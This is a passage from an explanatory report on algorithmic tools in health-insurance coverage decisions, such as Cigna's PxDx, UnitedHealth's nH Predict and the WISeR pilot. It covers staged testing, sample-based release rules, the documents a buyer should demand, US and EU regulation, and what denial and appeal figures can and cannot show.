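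Cigna replies that the reporting misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the software automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. It adds that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says its medical directors review the mismatched claims and have no incentive to deny them, and that the savings go to its clients.

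These are reasonable points about how much harm a denial can do, since an unpaid bill for a blood test is less serious than a cancelled operation. But the reply doesn't give a different figure for review time. If 1.2 seconds is right, the doctor can't catch errors before signing, and patients depend entirely on the list. Cigna could test this by adding 20 claims it knows to be payable to a batch of flagged claims and counting how many of the 20 the doctor denies.

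Cigna estimated some effects in advance. According to a 2014 company presentation that ProPublica obtained, adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, roughly $135 per denial. Cigna also predicted that customers would be annoyed. ProPublica mentions no estimate of how many of those patients needed the test, which a chart review would have provided.

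Cigna's reply says PxDx uses no algorithm or AI, and Cigna (2025) again denied in court that it is an "algorithm". The name matters little for testing, because a simple list can also contain wrong entries. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to continue, but as Courthouse News explains, such a ruling doesn't decide whether the claims are true. Under the schedule both sides proposed in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the arguments over certifying a class would run to March 2027.

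### A limited rollout

Only a staged rollout shows what happens once patients receive denial letters. The organisation randomly chooses which cases, clinics or counties start first and compares them with those still waiting. Amanda Renteria, who runs the civic-technology nonprofit Code for America, told Axios that states should try a tool in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. In Arkansas, testing in small counties first would have exposed large cuts while they affected far fewer people. Random selection makes the comparison more reliable, because small counties may differ from large ones and eligibility can fall for other reasons.

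Assigning individual cases at random requires the fewest patients, but a reviewer who handles cases from both groups may carry habits from one to the other. Assigning whole sites at random avoids this but requires more patients, because patients at the same site resemble one another and each additional one adds less information. The trial of refused requests described earlier needed about 6,500 patients in each group to detect a rise in readmissions from 20 to 22 percent. If each site contributes 200 patients and 1 percent of the variation lies between sites, that number rises to about 19,400 (a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99).

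The follow-up should include costs outside the programme's budget, because neither a caseload run nor a chart review can detect them. Arkansas estimated the average total cost of serving someone in ARChoices at $18,170, of which $8,504 paid for the programme's own services, compared with $50,100 for someone in a nursing home. Cutting the programme's services by 20 percent would save about $1,700 per person. If one in 20 of the people affected then moved into a nursing home, nearly all of the saving would disappear.

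To limit the risk to patients, the organisation can first let the software approve requests but not deny them, while people decide the rest as before. It should let the software propose denials only after that stage has run without long delays.

### Launch conditions and the WISeR pilot

CMS launched the WISeR pilot only six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, warned CMS that it had not fully tested its software, which would lack some functions. Records obtained by EFF show that the company blamed changing requirements, unclear governance and a lack of time for complete tests with doctors' offices. It therefore planned to approve every request at first, writing that "auto-affirming is the only path available" since CMS would not delay the launch.

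Approving everything was the right fallback, because it costs Medicare some money, while using untested software to refuse requests could leave people in pain. But an approval helps only if it reaches the clinic. Hanson reports that Innovaccer's online portal, due on 5 January, was not working a month later. In March, Ohio providers complained of long waits, and one described cases that had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number. These complaints came through a feedback form, so they don't show how common long waits were. An April status report still listed features that Innovaccer hadn't finished or tested.

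An organisation could avoid much of this by refusing to launch until it meets five conditions:

1. Testers have sent requests along the whole route, from a clinic's form to the letter a patient receives, including resubmissions and appeals.
2. Staff can process requests faster than they arrive.
3. If nobody has decided by the deadline, the system approves the request and tells the clinic.
4. A named official who gains nothing from the savings can postpone the launch.
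5. The organisation can return to its old process, and has checked that it may legally do so.

A short rehearsal can miss a staffing problem. A vendor that receives 200 requests a day and can finish 180 adds 20 to its backlog daily. The backlog takes 27 working days to reach three days' work (540 requests), so a two-week trial would look fine.

Arkansas shows why the last condition matters, because recipients there needed help every day while lawyers argued about how to calculate their hours. After the judge barred the formula in 2018, a federal official told the state that it couldn't let nurses use their discretion to set hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The state turned to an emergency rule, and the dispute over it led to a contempt order that the state's Supreme Court overturned in 2019.

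### A release rule with numbers

An organisation can set a simple minimum standard for release: clinicians read 59 randomly chosen proposed denials and find no error. An error here means a proposed refusal of care that meets the coverage rules. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen denials are all correct is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5 percent and n at 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. A system that gets 5 percent or more of its denials wrong would therefore pass less than one time in 20, so a pass gives 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent. Stricter limits require many more charts.

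| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Proposed denials to read, all correct |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 2% or more | 149 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

The organisation must set the sample size and the number of permitted errors before anyone reads a chart. A vendor whose true error rate is 5 percent has a 39 percent chance of passing at least once if it is allowed to draw ten fresh samples. After a failure, the vendor should have to find and correct the cause before it tries again.

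The rule also fails many good systems. A system with a 1 percent error rate will fail 45 percent of the time, because a single error in the 59 charts is enough to fail it. Reading 181 charts and allowing up to four errors gives the same protection against a 5 percent error rate, and a system with a 1 percent error rate then passes about 96 percent of the time.

These figures hold only if the readers judge every denial correctly. If they overlook one wrong denial in five, a clean sample of 59 rules out only error rates above 6.25 percent. The result also applies only to the version tested. Changing the threshold changes which requests the model denies, so the organisation has to draw a new sample.

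A system that passes testing can still harm many people. An error rate just under 5 percent would mean almost 1,000 wrong refusals among the 20,000 requests that two WISeR vendors refused in three months.

Small groups can have far higher error rates without affecting the overall result much. Suppose people with cerebral palsy account for 5 percent of proposed denials and half of their denials are wrong, while everyone else's are correct. The overall error rate is 2.5 percent, and a sample of 59 denials will contain no errors 22 percent of the time. The organisation should therefore list the groups it is worried about and have clinicians read 59 denials from each, or all of them if a group has fewer than 59.

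Sampling is worst at catching rare, severe harm. If one denial in 1,000 would lead to a death, 20,000 denials would lead to about 20 deaths, but a sample of 59 would have only about a 6 percent chance of including one, and the person reading the chart might not recognise it. For requests where a mistake could kill someone, such as urgent cancer treatment or help with breathing, the organisation should not let the model propose a denial.

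## Documents a buyer or regulator should demand

The person who approves a model usually didn't build or test it and must rely on what the developer, vendor or insurer provides. A brochure, an accuracy figure and a promise that clinicians decide every case won't reveal a bad training label or a fee for denials.

### The approval file

A reviewer should see nine items before signing a contract or letting a model affect anyone's care.

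| Item | Fault it can expose | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| The decision and the ideal target | Nobody has agreed what the model is for | "It identifies high-risk members" |
| The label, its exact definition, and the reason for choosing it | Cost or past denials standing in for need | "It predicts clinical risk using a proprietary outcome" |
| Labels the developer rejected | A label chosen because the data were handy | "No other outcome was suitable" |
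| Average need in each group at equal scores | Label-choice bias | "The model is equally accurate for all groups" |
| Every threshold, the reason for it, and a log of changes | Savings goals that work through the cut-off | "Clients can configure the thresholds" |
| Targets, appraisal forms and bonus rules for staff who use the output | A forecast that works as a limit | "We pay nobody to deny care" |
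| The vendor's payment terms | Profit from wrong refusals | "Our reviewers have no financial incentive" |
| Results of every trial, including failed ones | Faulty data feeds, reviewers who follow bad advice, harm to patients | "Independent studies support shorter stays" |
| Conditions for withdrawal, and who can order it | A system that nobody has the authority to stop | "We monitor performance continuously" |

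Many evasive answers are true. The commercial risk score that predicted cost was about equally well calibrated for Black and White patients in predicting cost. A company can truthfully state that no reviewer earns a bonus for denials even though the company itself collects a quarter of the money those denials save.

Another true but useless answer is that the model selects each group in proportion to its size. Suppose group B makes up 12 percent of a plan's members and 12 percent of the people the model selects. If the group also includes 18 percent of the members with serious unmet needs, the model still misses many of them.

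A good answer is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. For the invented hospital programme, the entry on the label might read:

> The model predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned hospital admission or die within 12 months without the programme (column "bad_outcome_12m"). We rejected total spending as the label because it is low for people who can't get to a doctor. We rejected the number of chronic conditions because it misses undiagnosed illness and counts mild conditions the same as serious ones. Our label misses pain, loss of function, and patients who can't get to a hospital. The attached list shows who would gain or lose a place under each label.

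The reviewer can then compare the named column with the one in the training code.

Withdrawal conditions should specify a numerical trigger and who can order the withdrawal. For example, a health plan could promise to stop the software from proposing denials if clinicians find five or more errors in a quarterly sample of 181, and let its chief medical officer order this without asking the finance department. The buyer should make the whole file part of the contract, so that a false statement is a breach, and require a new version whenever the label, a threshold or the payment terms change.

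### What the rules require in December 2026

None of the main rules requires all nine items, and the US ones rarely ask about the label.

| Rule or tool | Who it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage coverage rule | Private Medicare plans | Applies to coverage since January 2024 |
| Federal non-discrimination rule on decision support tools | Providers and insurers that receive federal health funding | Compliance deadline passed in May 2025 |
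| Federal "model card" rule | Developers of certified health-record software | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| California's SB 1120 | Health plans and insurers under state regulation | In force since January 2025 |
| Insurance commissioners' AI questionnaire | Insurers in states that choose to use it | Piloted in 12 states in 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Developers and users of "high-risk" systems | Law since 2024, with high-risk duties phased in later |

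### Rules about individual denials

The Medicare Advantage rule requires a plan to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances. CMS said in February 2024 guidance that plans may use algorithms to assist in this. But according to AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, CMS also said that an algorithm would break the rule if it based coverage decisions on a larger data set instead of the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes. The plan must ensure that its software complies, according to the Heart Rhythm Society's *CMS Releases FAQs on Medicare Advantage Plan Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so it can't pass that duty to a vendor.

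This rule governs the final decision. If a physician makes that decision from the patient's records, as UnitedHealth says, the nH Predict tool appears to comply. The plan doesn't have to show which patients' stays the developers used to train the tool, or whether managers grade coordinators on how closely they follow its predictions. CMS proposed further AI safeguards for these plans in late 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

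California's SB 1120 bars a health plan's software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified clinician may make that decision. The software can't rely solely on group data, and the plan must review its performance periodically and open it to state inspection. Maryland has a similar law that requires a review at least every quarter. Texas bars automated systems from making adverse decisions, even in part, and Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally. But federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so these laws would do little for Mrs. Ortega.

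A clinician's signature on a denial doesn't show whether the model predicts the right thing. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and sends the 400 with the highest predicted cost to physicians, who apply the coverage rules perfectly and refuse 40. Every decision they sign is valid, but patients who need expensive care bear all the delay and paperwork, and nobody has checked the 600 cheaper requests for useless care. In care management, patients who aren't selected receive no denial, so there is nothing for a clinician to sign.

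### The non-discrimination rule

The federal non-discrimination rule covers care management. It bars providers and insurers that take federal health money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". These tools include utilization management software, according to the law firm Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, and even paper flowcharts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

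*Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. Its weakness is that it identifies tools by their inputs and doesn't mention the label, which is the outcome a tool is trained to predict. The commercial risk score used age and sex but not race, so a hospital would have had to examine it. But a hospital that went by the list of inputs would have looked for unfairness by age and sex and could have missed the racial gap.

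The duty to search doesn't cover a tool that uses none of these inputs, although the general ban still applies. Income and distance from a clinic aren't protected characteristics, so a label that understates the needs of poor or rural patients might not break any rule unless it also disadvantages a protected group.

Enforcement is uncertain. Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology reported that the health department had taken down several online compliance resources and that its intentions had become less clear. In June 2026 the department announced it would not enforce the parts of the regulation that a court had struck down. LeadingAge, which represents non-profit providers of care for older people, says those parts concern the definition of sex discrimination, so the ruling doesn't appear to affect decision tools.

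### The end of federal model cards

The rule closest to a federal approval file is about to disappear. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about the tool, according to a post on a medical AI blog, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among them who paid for the tool, its output, its intended use, and its training and test data. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these disclosures, known as model cards, to nutrition labels.

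A card that listed "predicted annual cost" as the output and "selecting patients for care management" as the intended use would let a careful buyer spot the problem quickly. The cards don't cover staff targets or a vendor's share of savings. They also apply only to certified record software, not to an insurer's own review tool.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed removing 34 of its 60 criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it removed only 14. ONC did, however, abolish the model cards. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the non-discrimination rule.

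A large majority of the public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the cards are read mainly by the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. That is a strong reply, because a purchasing committee has reason to study how a developer validated a score even if a nurse on a night shift doesn't. The Food and Drug Administration also doesn't review many of these tools. Hospitals should save copies of their current tools' cards before 28 December. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into purchase contracts and asking for them again with every model update.

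### Insurance commissioners' questionnaire

State insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which has been developing questions for examiners to ask insurers. The draft in NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) starts with a count of the insurer's models by activity, with a row for utilization review, prior authorization and level-of-care decisions. Further forms cover how the insurer tests its own and its vendors' systems, whether those systems suit their intended use, and what data they rely on.

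An insurer could answer all of this without revealing much about a tool like nH Predict. The form that asks about high-risk systems lets the insurer decide which systems are high-risk, although examiners may ask how it decided. The draft also counts a model as directly affecting consumers if it "augments" or "automates" decisions, but leaves out a third category, "supportive". An insurer that regards a length-of-stay forecast as a planning aid might put it in that category. The drafters had also provisionally removed the word "indirectly" from a question about effects on consumers. With that word, the question could have covered a forecast that influences which patients a coordinator refers.

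The pilot started in March and was due to end in September. Regulators planned two rounds of public comment before considering a final version at the NAIC's autumn meeting, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. Any final version would be optional for states.

Some states may go further on their own. Connecticut has proposed that insurers continually test the AI they use in underwriting and claims and have a way to halt unauthorised actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). The halt mechanism resembles the last item in the approval file, but it is meant for software that exceeds its instructions, not software that follows bad ones. California's insurance department is still gathering information from insurers and plans a public workshop (Insurance Journal, 2026, *California Seeks Insurer Input on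 AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*).

### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who qualifies for health services and other essential benefits, or if insurers use it to assess risk and set prices in health and life insurance. The Act doesn't list a private insurer's review of individual claims, so a European version of nH Predict could fall outside these categories unless the insurer was acting for a public authority.

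For the systems it does cover, the Act requires more useful disclosures than the US rules do. Developers must document what they designed the system to optimise and state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. For a cost-based risk score, accurate documentation would have to state that the developers used spending to measure need.

Developers must also examine their data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues criticize the law for not defining a method. They also note that laws and standards emphasize including enough people from every group in the data, so a developer could thoroughly document its work on representation and still keep a biased label.

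The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so a buyer should confirm which date applies to its vendor.

### Trade secrets, gaming and burden

Insurers and vendors have real reasons to resist wide disclosure. A competitor could copy a model that cost millions to build. A clinic that knew which phrases raise a request's score could add them to every request, and the insurer would pay for more useless care. An insurer that operates in many states may have to answer similar questions in a different format for each state's regulator.

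Insurers have made this argument against the NAIC's project. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reports that trade groups representing health insurers and others sent a joint letter about the draft and wanted the pilot to be voluntary. An industry representative said that insurers saw no need for a model law on AI and preferred further guidance, according to NAIC minutes (2025).

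These objections apply to some items in the file much more than others. A competitor gains very little from the name of the label, and a doctor can't do much with the knowledge that a score predicts next year's spending. Exact model weights and approval thresholds are easier to exploit, so an insurer has a better case for keeping them from the public. Its case for hiding coverage criteria is weak, because Medicare Advantage plans already have to publish theirs.

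An auditor can test a secret model without seeing its code:

1. The auditor sends the vendor a file of past patients' inputs, without their names or later outcomes.
2. The vendor runs the model and returns a score for each patient.
3. The auditor compares need across groups at equal scores, using outcomes that the vendor never saw.
4. To catch a vendor that substitutes a better model for the test, the auditor includes some patients whom the live system has already scored and checks that the scores match.

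This wouldn't reveal how the developers trained the model, so the auditor would also need to see the label and the source of the training records under a confidentiality agreement. A buyer can make that access a condition of purchase, whereas the plaintiffs in the Lokken case had to persuade a court that nH Predict's data and code were relevant.

The invented chart review of 118 proposed decisions cost $17,700, or about 89 cents per refusal for an insurer with 20,000 refusals a year. A small insurer with 500 refusals a year would pay about $35 per refusal, so regulators could let small insurers share a review if they use the same version of a vendor's model with the same thresholds. Regulators could also exempt software that only sorts mail or answers billing questions. The NAIC's draft already lets an insurer refer to an answer it gave another state, if that answer is still current.

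The NAIC pilot keeps insurers' answers confidential under each state's examination rules, so a regulator could learn that a model ranks a group of patients too low without those patients or their doctors ever hearing of it. A reasonable compromise is to keep code, weights and patient records confidential but publish the label, the type of payment contract, the measured gap between groups and the error rate among proposed denials. Nonalgorithmic similarly notes that the public learned about the WISeR vendors' failures because CMS had checked on them and kept records that others could obtain.

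### How many organisations test their own models

Without model cards, hospitals will depend more on their own testing, and many haven't done much. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, about 65 percent used predictive models (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025, *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*). Of those, 61 percent had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44 percent had checked for bias. Both shares were higher in a federal analysis of the following year's survey, so local testing seems to be spreading.

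Even these figures probably overstate how many hospitals would catch a bad label, because a hospital could truthfully report doing both kinds of test if it had only compared predicted with actual spending, overall and by race.

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher profit margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test models locally. A small hospital that buys a score with its record software may have no data scientist to run an audit, so it is among the buyers that most need the vendor's model card. It could join other hospitals in asking for the same file and paying for one audit, though each would still need to check the result on its own patients.

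Less is known about insurers. In an NAIC survey published in 2025, 84 percent of 93 health insurers said they used AI or machine learning, but an insurer's statement that it uses or governs AI doesn't show what its tests compare.

Professional standards partly fill the gap. Under the US actuarial standard on modelling, actuaries should confirm that a model suits its intended purpose, so an insurer's own actuary has grounds to object if someone uses a cost forecast to rank patients by need. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance encouraging hospitals to test and monitor AI tools locally. Hospitals don't have to follow it to keep their accreditation.

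## What denial and appeal figures show after release

Once an insurer is using a model, outsiders can usually see only how many requests the insurer refused, how many patients appealed and how many won. The share of successful appeals leaves out everyone who didn't appeal, so it isn't an error rate for all refusals, though people often treat it as one.

### Denials of post-acute care in June 2024

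The best recent figures come from two studies that the US health department's inspector general released in June 2026. Both use requests that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers decided in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers admission to skilled nursing facilities. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation facilities. The table uses the summary in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

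| | Skilled nursing facility | Rehabilitation facility | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 95% | 43% | 36% |

Denial rates varied widely among insurers. HHS OIG found that one insurer denied 0.4 percent of nursing-facility requests and another denied 23 percent. For long-term care hospitals, CVS denied 80 percent of requests, Humana 72 percent and UnitedHealth 71 percent, while the other 16 insurers together denied 42 percent, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

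Differences in patients' health probably can't explain gaps this wide, but the gaps don't show which insurers are right. The insurer that denied 0.4 percent may be paying for useless stays. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* reports that investigators said they couldn't determine from the data alone how many denials were inappropriate.

Insurers denied 40 percent of requests for people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11 percent for everyone else, a difference that the averages don't show. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* gives the insurers' reasons. Some said these residents could return to their nursing home and have occasional skilled nursing or outpatient therapy there. Others said some residents were too impaired to benefit from daily therapy. Either reason could be true of a particular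 patient, but denying the request also saves the plan money, so someone would have to read the patients' charts to tell whether the denials were justified.

### How many of the denials were wrong

Suppose insurers receive 1,000 requests for nursing-facility admission. At the June 2024 rates, they deny 120. Patients or their doctors appeal about 22 of those denials, leaving about 98 unappealed, and win about 21 of the appeals.

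If every reversal marks a wrong denial and every failed appeal a correct one, at least 21 of the 120 denials were wrong, or about 17 percent. If all 98 unappealed denials were wrong too, the share is about 99 percent. In general, if a is the share of denials appealed and r is the share of appeals that succeed:

a × r ≤ share of denials that were wrong ≤ a × r + (1 − a)

The same calculation gives a range of 13 to 82 percent for rehabilitation facilities and 13 to 77 percent for long-term care hospitals. Comparing settings by the share of appeals that succeed can also be misleading. That share is highest for nursing facilities, but insurers reversed about 84 denials per 1,000 requests for long-term care hospitals, four times as many as for nursing facilities. This is because they denied far more of the requests for long-term care hospitals.

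The 95 percent success rate cannot be assumed to hold for unappealed denials, because appeals are another case of selective labels. Doctors may appeal only the cases they expect to win, which would make the remaining denials more often correct. But a patient who is confused, exhausted or alone may not appeal even a plainly wrong denial.

### Why insurers reverse their own decisions

Even the 17 percent minimum holds only if every reversal corrected a mistake. A hospital may send a request without the latest therapy notes and add them when it appeals. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, complained that the inspector general had ignored missing documents and other administrative reasons for denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues. If half of the 21 reversals happened for such reasons, and those denials were correct on the evidence then available, the minimum falls to about 9 percent.

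However, insurers sometimes ask for documents they don't need. HHS OIG's 2022 report describes a 64-year-old with a leg infection and bedsores who could stand for only a few minutes at a time. The insurer refused to cover a nursing facility stay, saying it needed the most recent therapy records, and then approved the stay on appeal. Physicians who reviewed the case for the inspector general found that the records the insurer originally had were sufficient.

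An insurer may also reverse a denial because it doesn't want to contest the appeal. KFF explains that if a plan upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a loss there hurts the plan's quality rating. Conceding costs a plan little when few people appeal. In the example, a plan that conceded every appeal would still have refused 98 of the 120 stays.

Becker's Payer Issues reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its nursing-facility denials that were appealed. If an insurer has a policy of conceding appeals, its overturn rate will be close to 100 percent no matter how many of its denials are wrong. The published figures don't show whether UnitedHealth has such a policy.

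Patients who win their appeals can still be harmed by the wait. Appeal decisions took an average of six days, and 17 percent took ten days or more, according to LeadingAge. For the 22 appeals in the example, that adds up to about 130 days of waiting, much of it in hospital beds. Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspector general's warning that extra hospital days can increase the risk of infections and falls. The inspector general also warned that people with brain injuries tend to recover less function when they wait longer for rehabilitation.

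### The 2022 review of randomly chosen denials

To learn about denials that nobody appealed, someone has to read a random sample of them. For the 2022 report, the inspector general sampled 250 of the prior-authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Three of the denials were ineligible.

Coding experts compared the other 247 with the coverage rules and sent those that required medical judgment to a physician. If the physician thought the care was necessary, a panel of three physicians had to agree before the case could count as a wrong denial. If the physician thought it unnecessary, the inspector general accepted the denial. The procedure was therefore somewhat more likely to miss a wrong denial than to count a correct denial as wrong.

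HHS OIG estimated that 13.3 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.9 to 19.3 percent. Insurers reversed only about a fifth of these denials within three months (2.8 ÷ 13.3 = 21 percent). They reversed every wrong denial in the sample that a patient or doctor appealed, but most wrong denials were not appealed.

Insurers objected that the report exaggerated the problem. In ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022), AHIP points out that insurers approved 95 percent of prior-authorization requests in 2018. If 13 percent of the other 5 percent were wrongly denied, that is about 7 in every 1,000 requests. That rate is low, but the program is so large that HHS OIG still projected about 85,000 wrong denials a year at these 15 insurers.

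The 13 percent figure may not apply to nursing-facility admissions in 2024. If it did, about 16 of the 120 denials in the example would be wrong, fewer than the 21 that insurers reversed. Either insurers wrongly deny these admissions more often than other care, or some reversals didn't correct a mistake. The 2022 sample can't show which is true because it covered all kinds of services and included too few nursing-facility cases for a separate estimate.

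The rules have also become clearer since 2019. Many of the wrong denials came from insurers' own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, and the inspector general couldn't always tell whether Medicare's guidance allowed them. According to HHS OIG, CMS had carried out all three of the report's recommendations by July 2025, including one for new guidance on such criteria. LeadingAge reports that the inspector general now plans to review a sample of post-acute case files. That review should provide the missing figure.

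### The alleged 90 percent error rate

The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit allege that UnitedHealth knows the tool has a 90 percent error rate. They base this on a claim in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* that more than 90 percent of patients' denials are reversed through internal appeals or hearings before a federal judge. They make that claim "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove.

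Even if the claim is true, it covers only appealed denials. The plaintiffs also say only about 0.2 percent of members appeal. By their figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would know whether the other 99,800 denials were correct, so the share of wrong denials could be from about 0.2 percent to almost 100 percent.

The 0.2 percent figure comes from a KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly serve people under 65. For nursing-facility admissions in Medicare Advantage, the inspector general found an appeal rate 90 times as high.

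A reliable figure for wrong denials still wouldn't measure the accuracy of nH Predict, which forecasts how many days of care a patient will need. The insurer could wrongly stop paying after day 12 even if the tool had correctly forecast 17. Overturn rates were also high before UnitedHealth began using the tool in July 2019. HHS OIG found that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 75 percent of appealed denials between 2014 and 2016.

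Appeals by patients whose coverage is ending are more relevant, because coordinators still use nH Predict to help decide when to review a stay. If a patient files on time, the appeal goes to an independent reviewer instead of the plan, according to CMS's *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review*. The plan therefore can't raise the overturn rate by conceding at an internal appeal.

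Acentra, a company that conducts these reviews, says in *Case Review Connections* that its reviewers initially disagreed with 42 percent of the notices ending nursing-facility coverage for Medicare Advantage members and 37 percent of those for people in traditional Medicare. The American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026) reports 48 percent for Medicare Advantage, citing a more recent Acentra presentation.

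These rates are well below 90 percent but still high enough to cause concern. They cover many insurers besides UnitedHealth, and again only patients who appealed. The figure for traditional Medicare suggests that reviewers would often disagree about when a stay should end even without a private plan or forecasting tool.

### What naviHealth's admission figures measure

naviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility admission requests in the 2026 study and denied 14 percent of them. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11 percent, and other contractors denied 9 percent. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97 percent, according to HHS OIG. LeadingAge treats the 97 percent as a sign of how often naviHealth's algorithm gets decisions wrong.

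The figures don't support that conclusion. They cover requests for admission in June 2024, and UnitedHealth Group says care coordinators stopped using nH Predict for any part of prior authorization in May 2023. If that is true, the 14 and 97 percent figures don't measure the tool. UnitedHealth also can't use them to show that the tool is safe, because they leave out decisions to end a stay that has already begun. LeadingAge says nursing facilities typically submit two to four further requests during each stay.

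naviHealth also denied 73 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68 percent for rehabilitation facilities, Becker's Payer Issues reports, although the company says it doesn't use nH Predict for either. The explanation may be its reviewers, its criteria or the requests it receives. The inspector general questioned whether insurers train and supervise their contractors properly, which is a reasonable concern whatever software the contractors use.

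### A monitoring plan

An insurer can estimate its own error rate much more precisely than outsiders can, because it has the case files. For each request, it should record:

- the type of care, and whether the request concerns admission or a longer stay
- the contractor, the model version, the threshold, and whether the reviewer saw the model's output
- the reason for any denial, and the documents available that day
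- any appeal, any new documents, and who made the final decision

An average can hide a bad update if the figures aren't broken down by model version. For example, if one version gets 4 percent of its denials wrong, its replacement gets 12 percent wrong, and each produces half of the year's denials, the error rate for the year is 8 percent.

The inspector general has recommended that CMS collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG lists the recommendation as unimplemented, with an update expected on 7 December 2026. KFF reports that CMS is testing collecting figures for each service and expects to require them from 2027, but that the data won't be available for several years. The inspector general's recommendation doesn't mention model versions, so an insurer shouldn't wait for CMS before recording them.

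Every three months, clinicians should read a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. For each one, they should judge whether the request met the coverage rules on the documents the insurer had when it denied the request, and whether it meets them on the full record. If it meets them only on the full record, the insurer needs a better way to obtain documents.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,200 nursing-facility denials in a quarter, with the appeal and reversal rates from the 2026 study.

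| Denials | Number | Charts read | Found wrong on the original documents | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not appealed | 984 | 181 | 18 | 98 |
| Appealed and reversed | 205 | 100 | 60 | 123 |
| Appealed and upheld | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

An estimated 221 denials, or 18 percent, were wrong, with a 95 percent interval from about 14 to 22 percent. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, appeal figures alone would place the share anywhere from 17 to 99 percent. At the earlier cost of $150 per chart, reading the 292 charts costs $43,800, or about $37 per denial. The clinicians should start reading within days of each denial, while the insurer can still approve care for patients it wrongly refused.

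An audit of whether staff followed procedure doesn't show how many of the patients denied care needed it. In an audit of Health Share, a Medicaid plan, HHS OIG estimated that the plan broke at least one federal or state requirement in handling 21 percent of the denied requests the audit covered, but these violations included late notices and failures to consult the provider.

The insurer should also follow patients for 90 days after they leave hospital, including those who switch plans. It should count falls, readmissions and deaths, and record whether patients can live at home and how long they waited for a decision. It should compare refused patients with similar patients whom it approved at random, or with patients who made similar requests before the model changed. Comparing them with approved patients in general would mislead, because those patients were probably sicker.

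Harm can easily go unnoticed in one quarter's outcomes. If 20 percent of the 984 patients who didn't appeal would normally return to hospital, chance alone can move that figure by 2.5 percentage points in either direction. With a year of data, chance can move it by about 1.2 points.

### When to withdraw a model

The withdrawal conditions in the approval file could include these limits.

| Finding | Action |
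|---|---|
| Five or more wrong denials among 181 unappealed ones | Stop the software from proposing denials |
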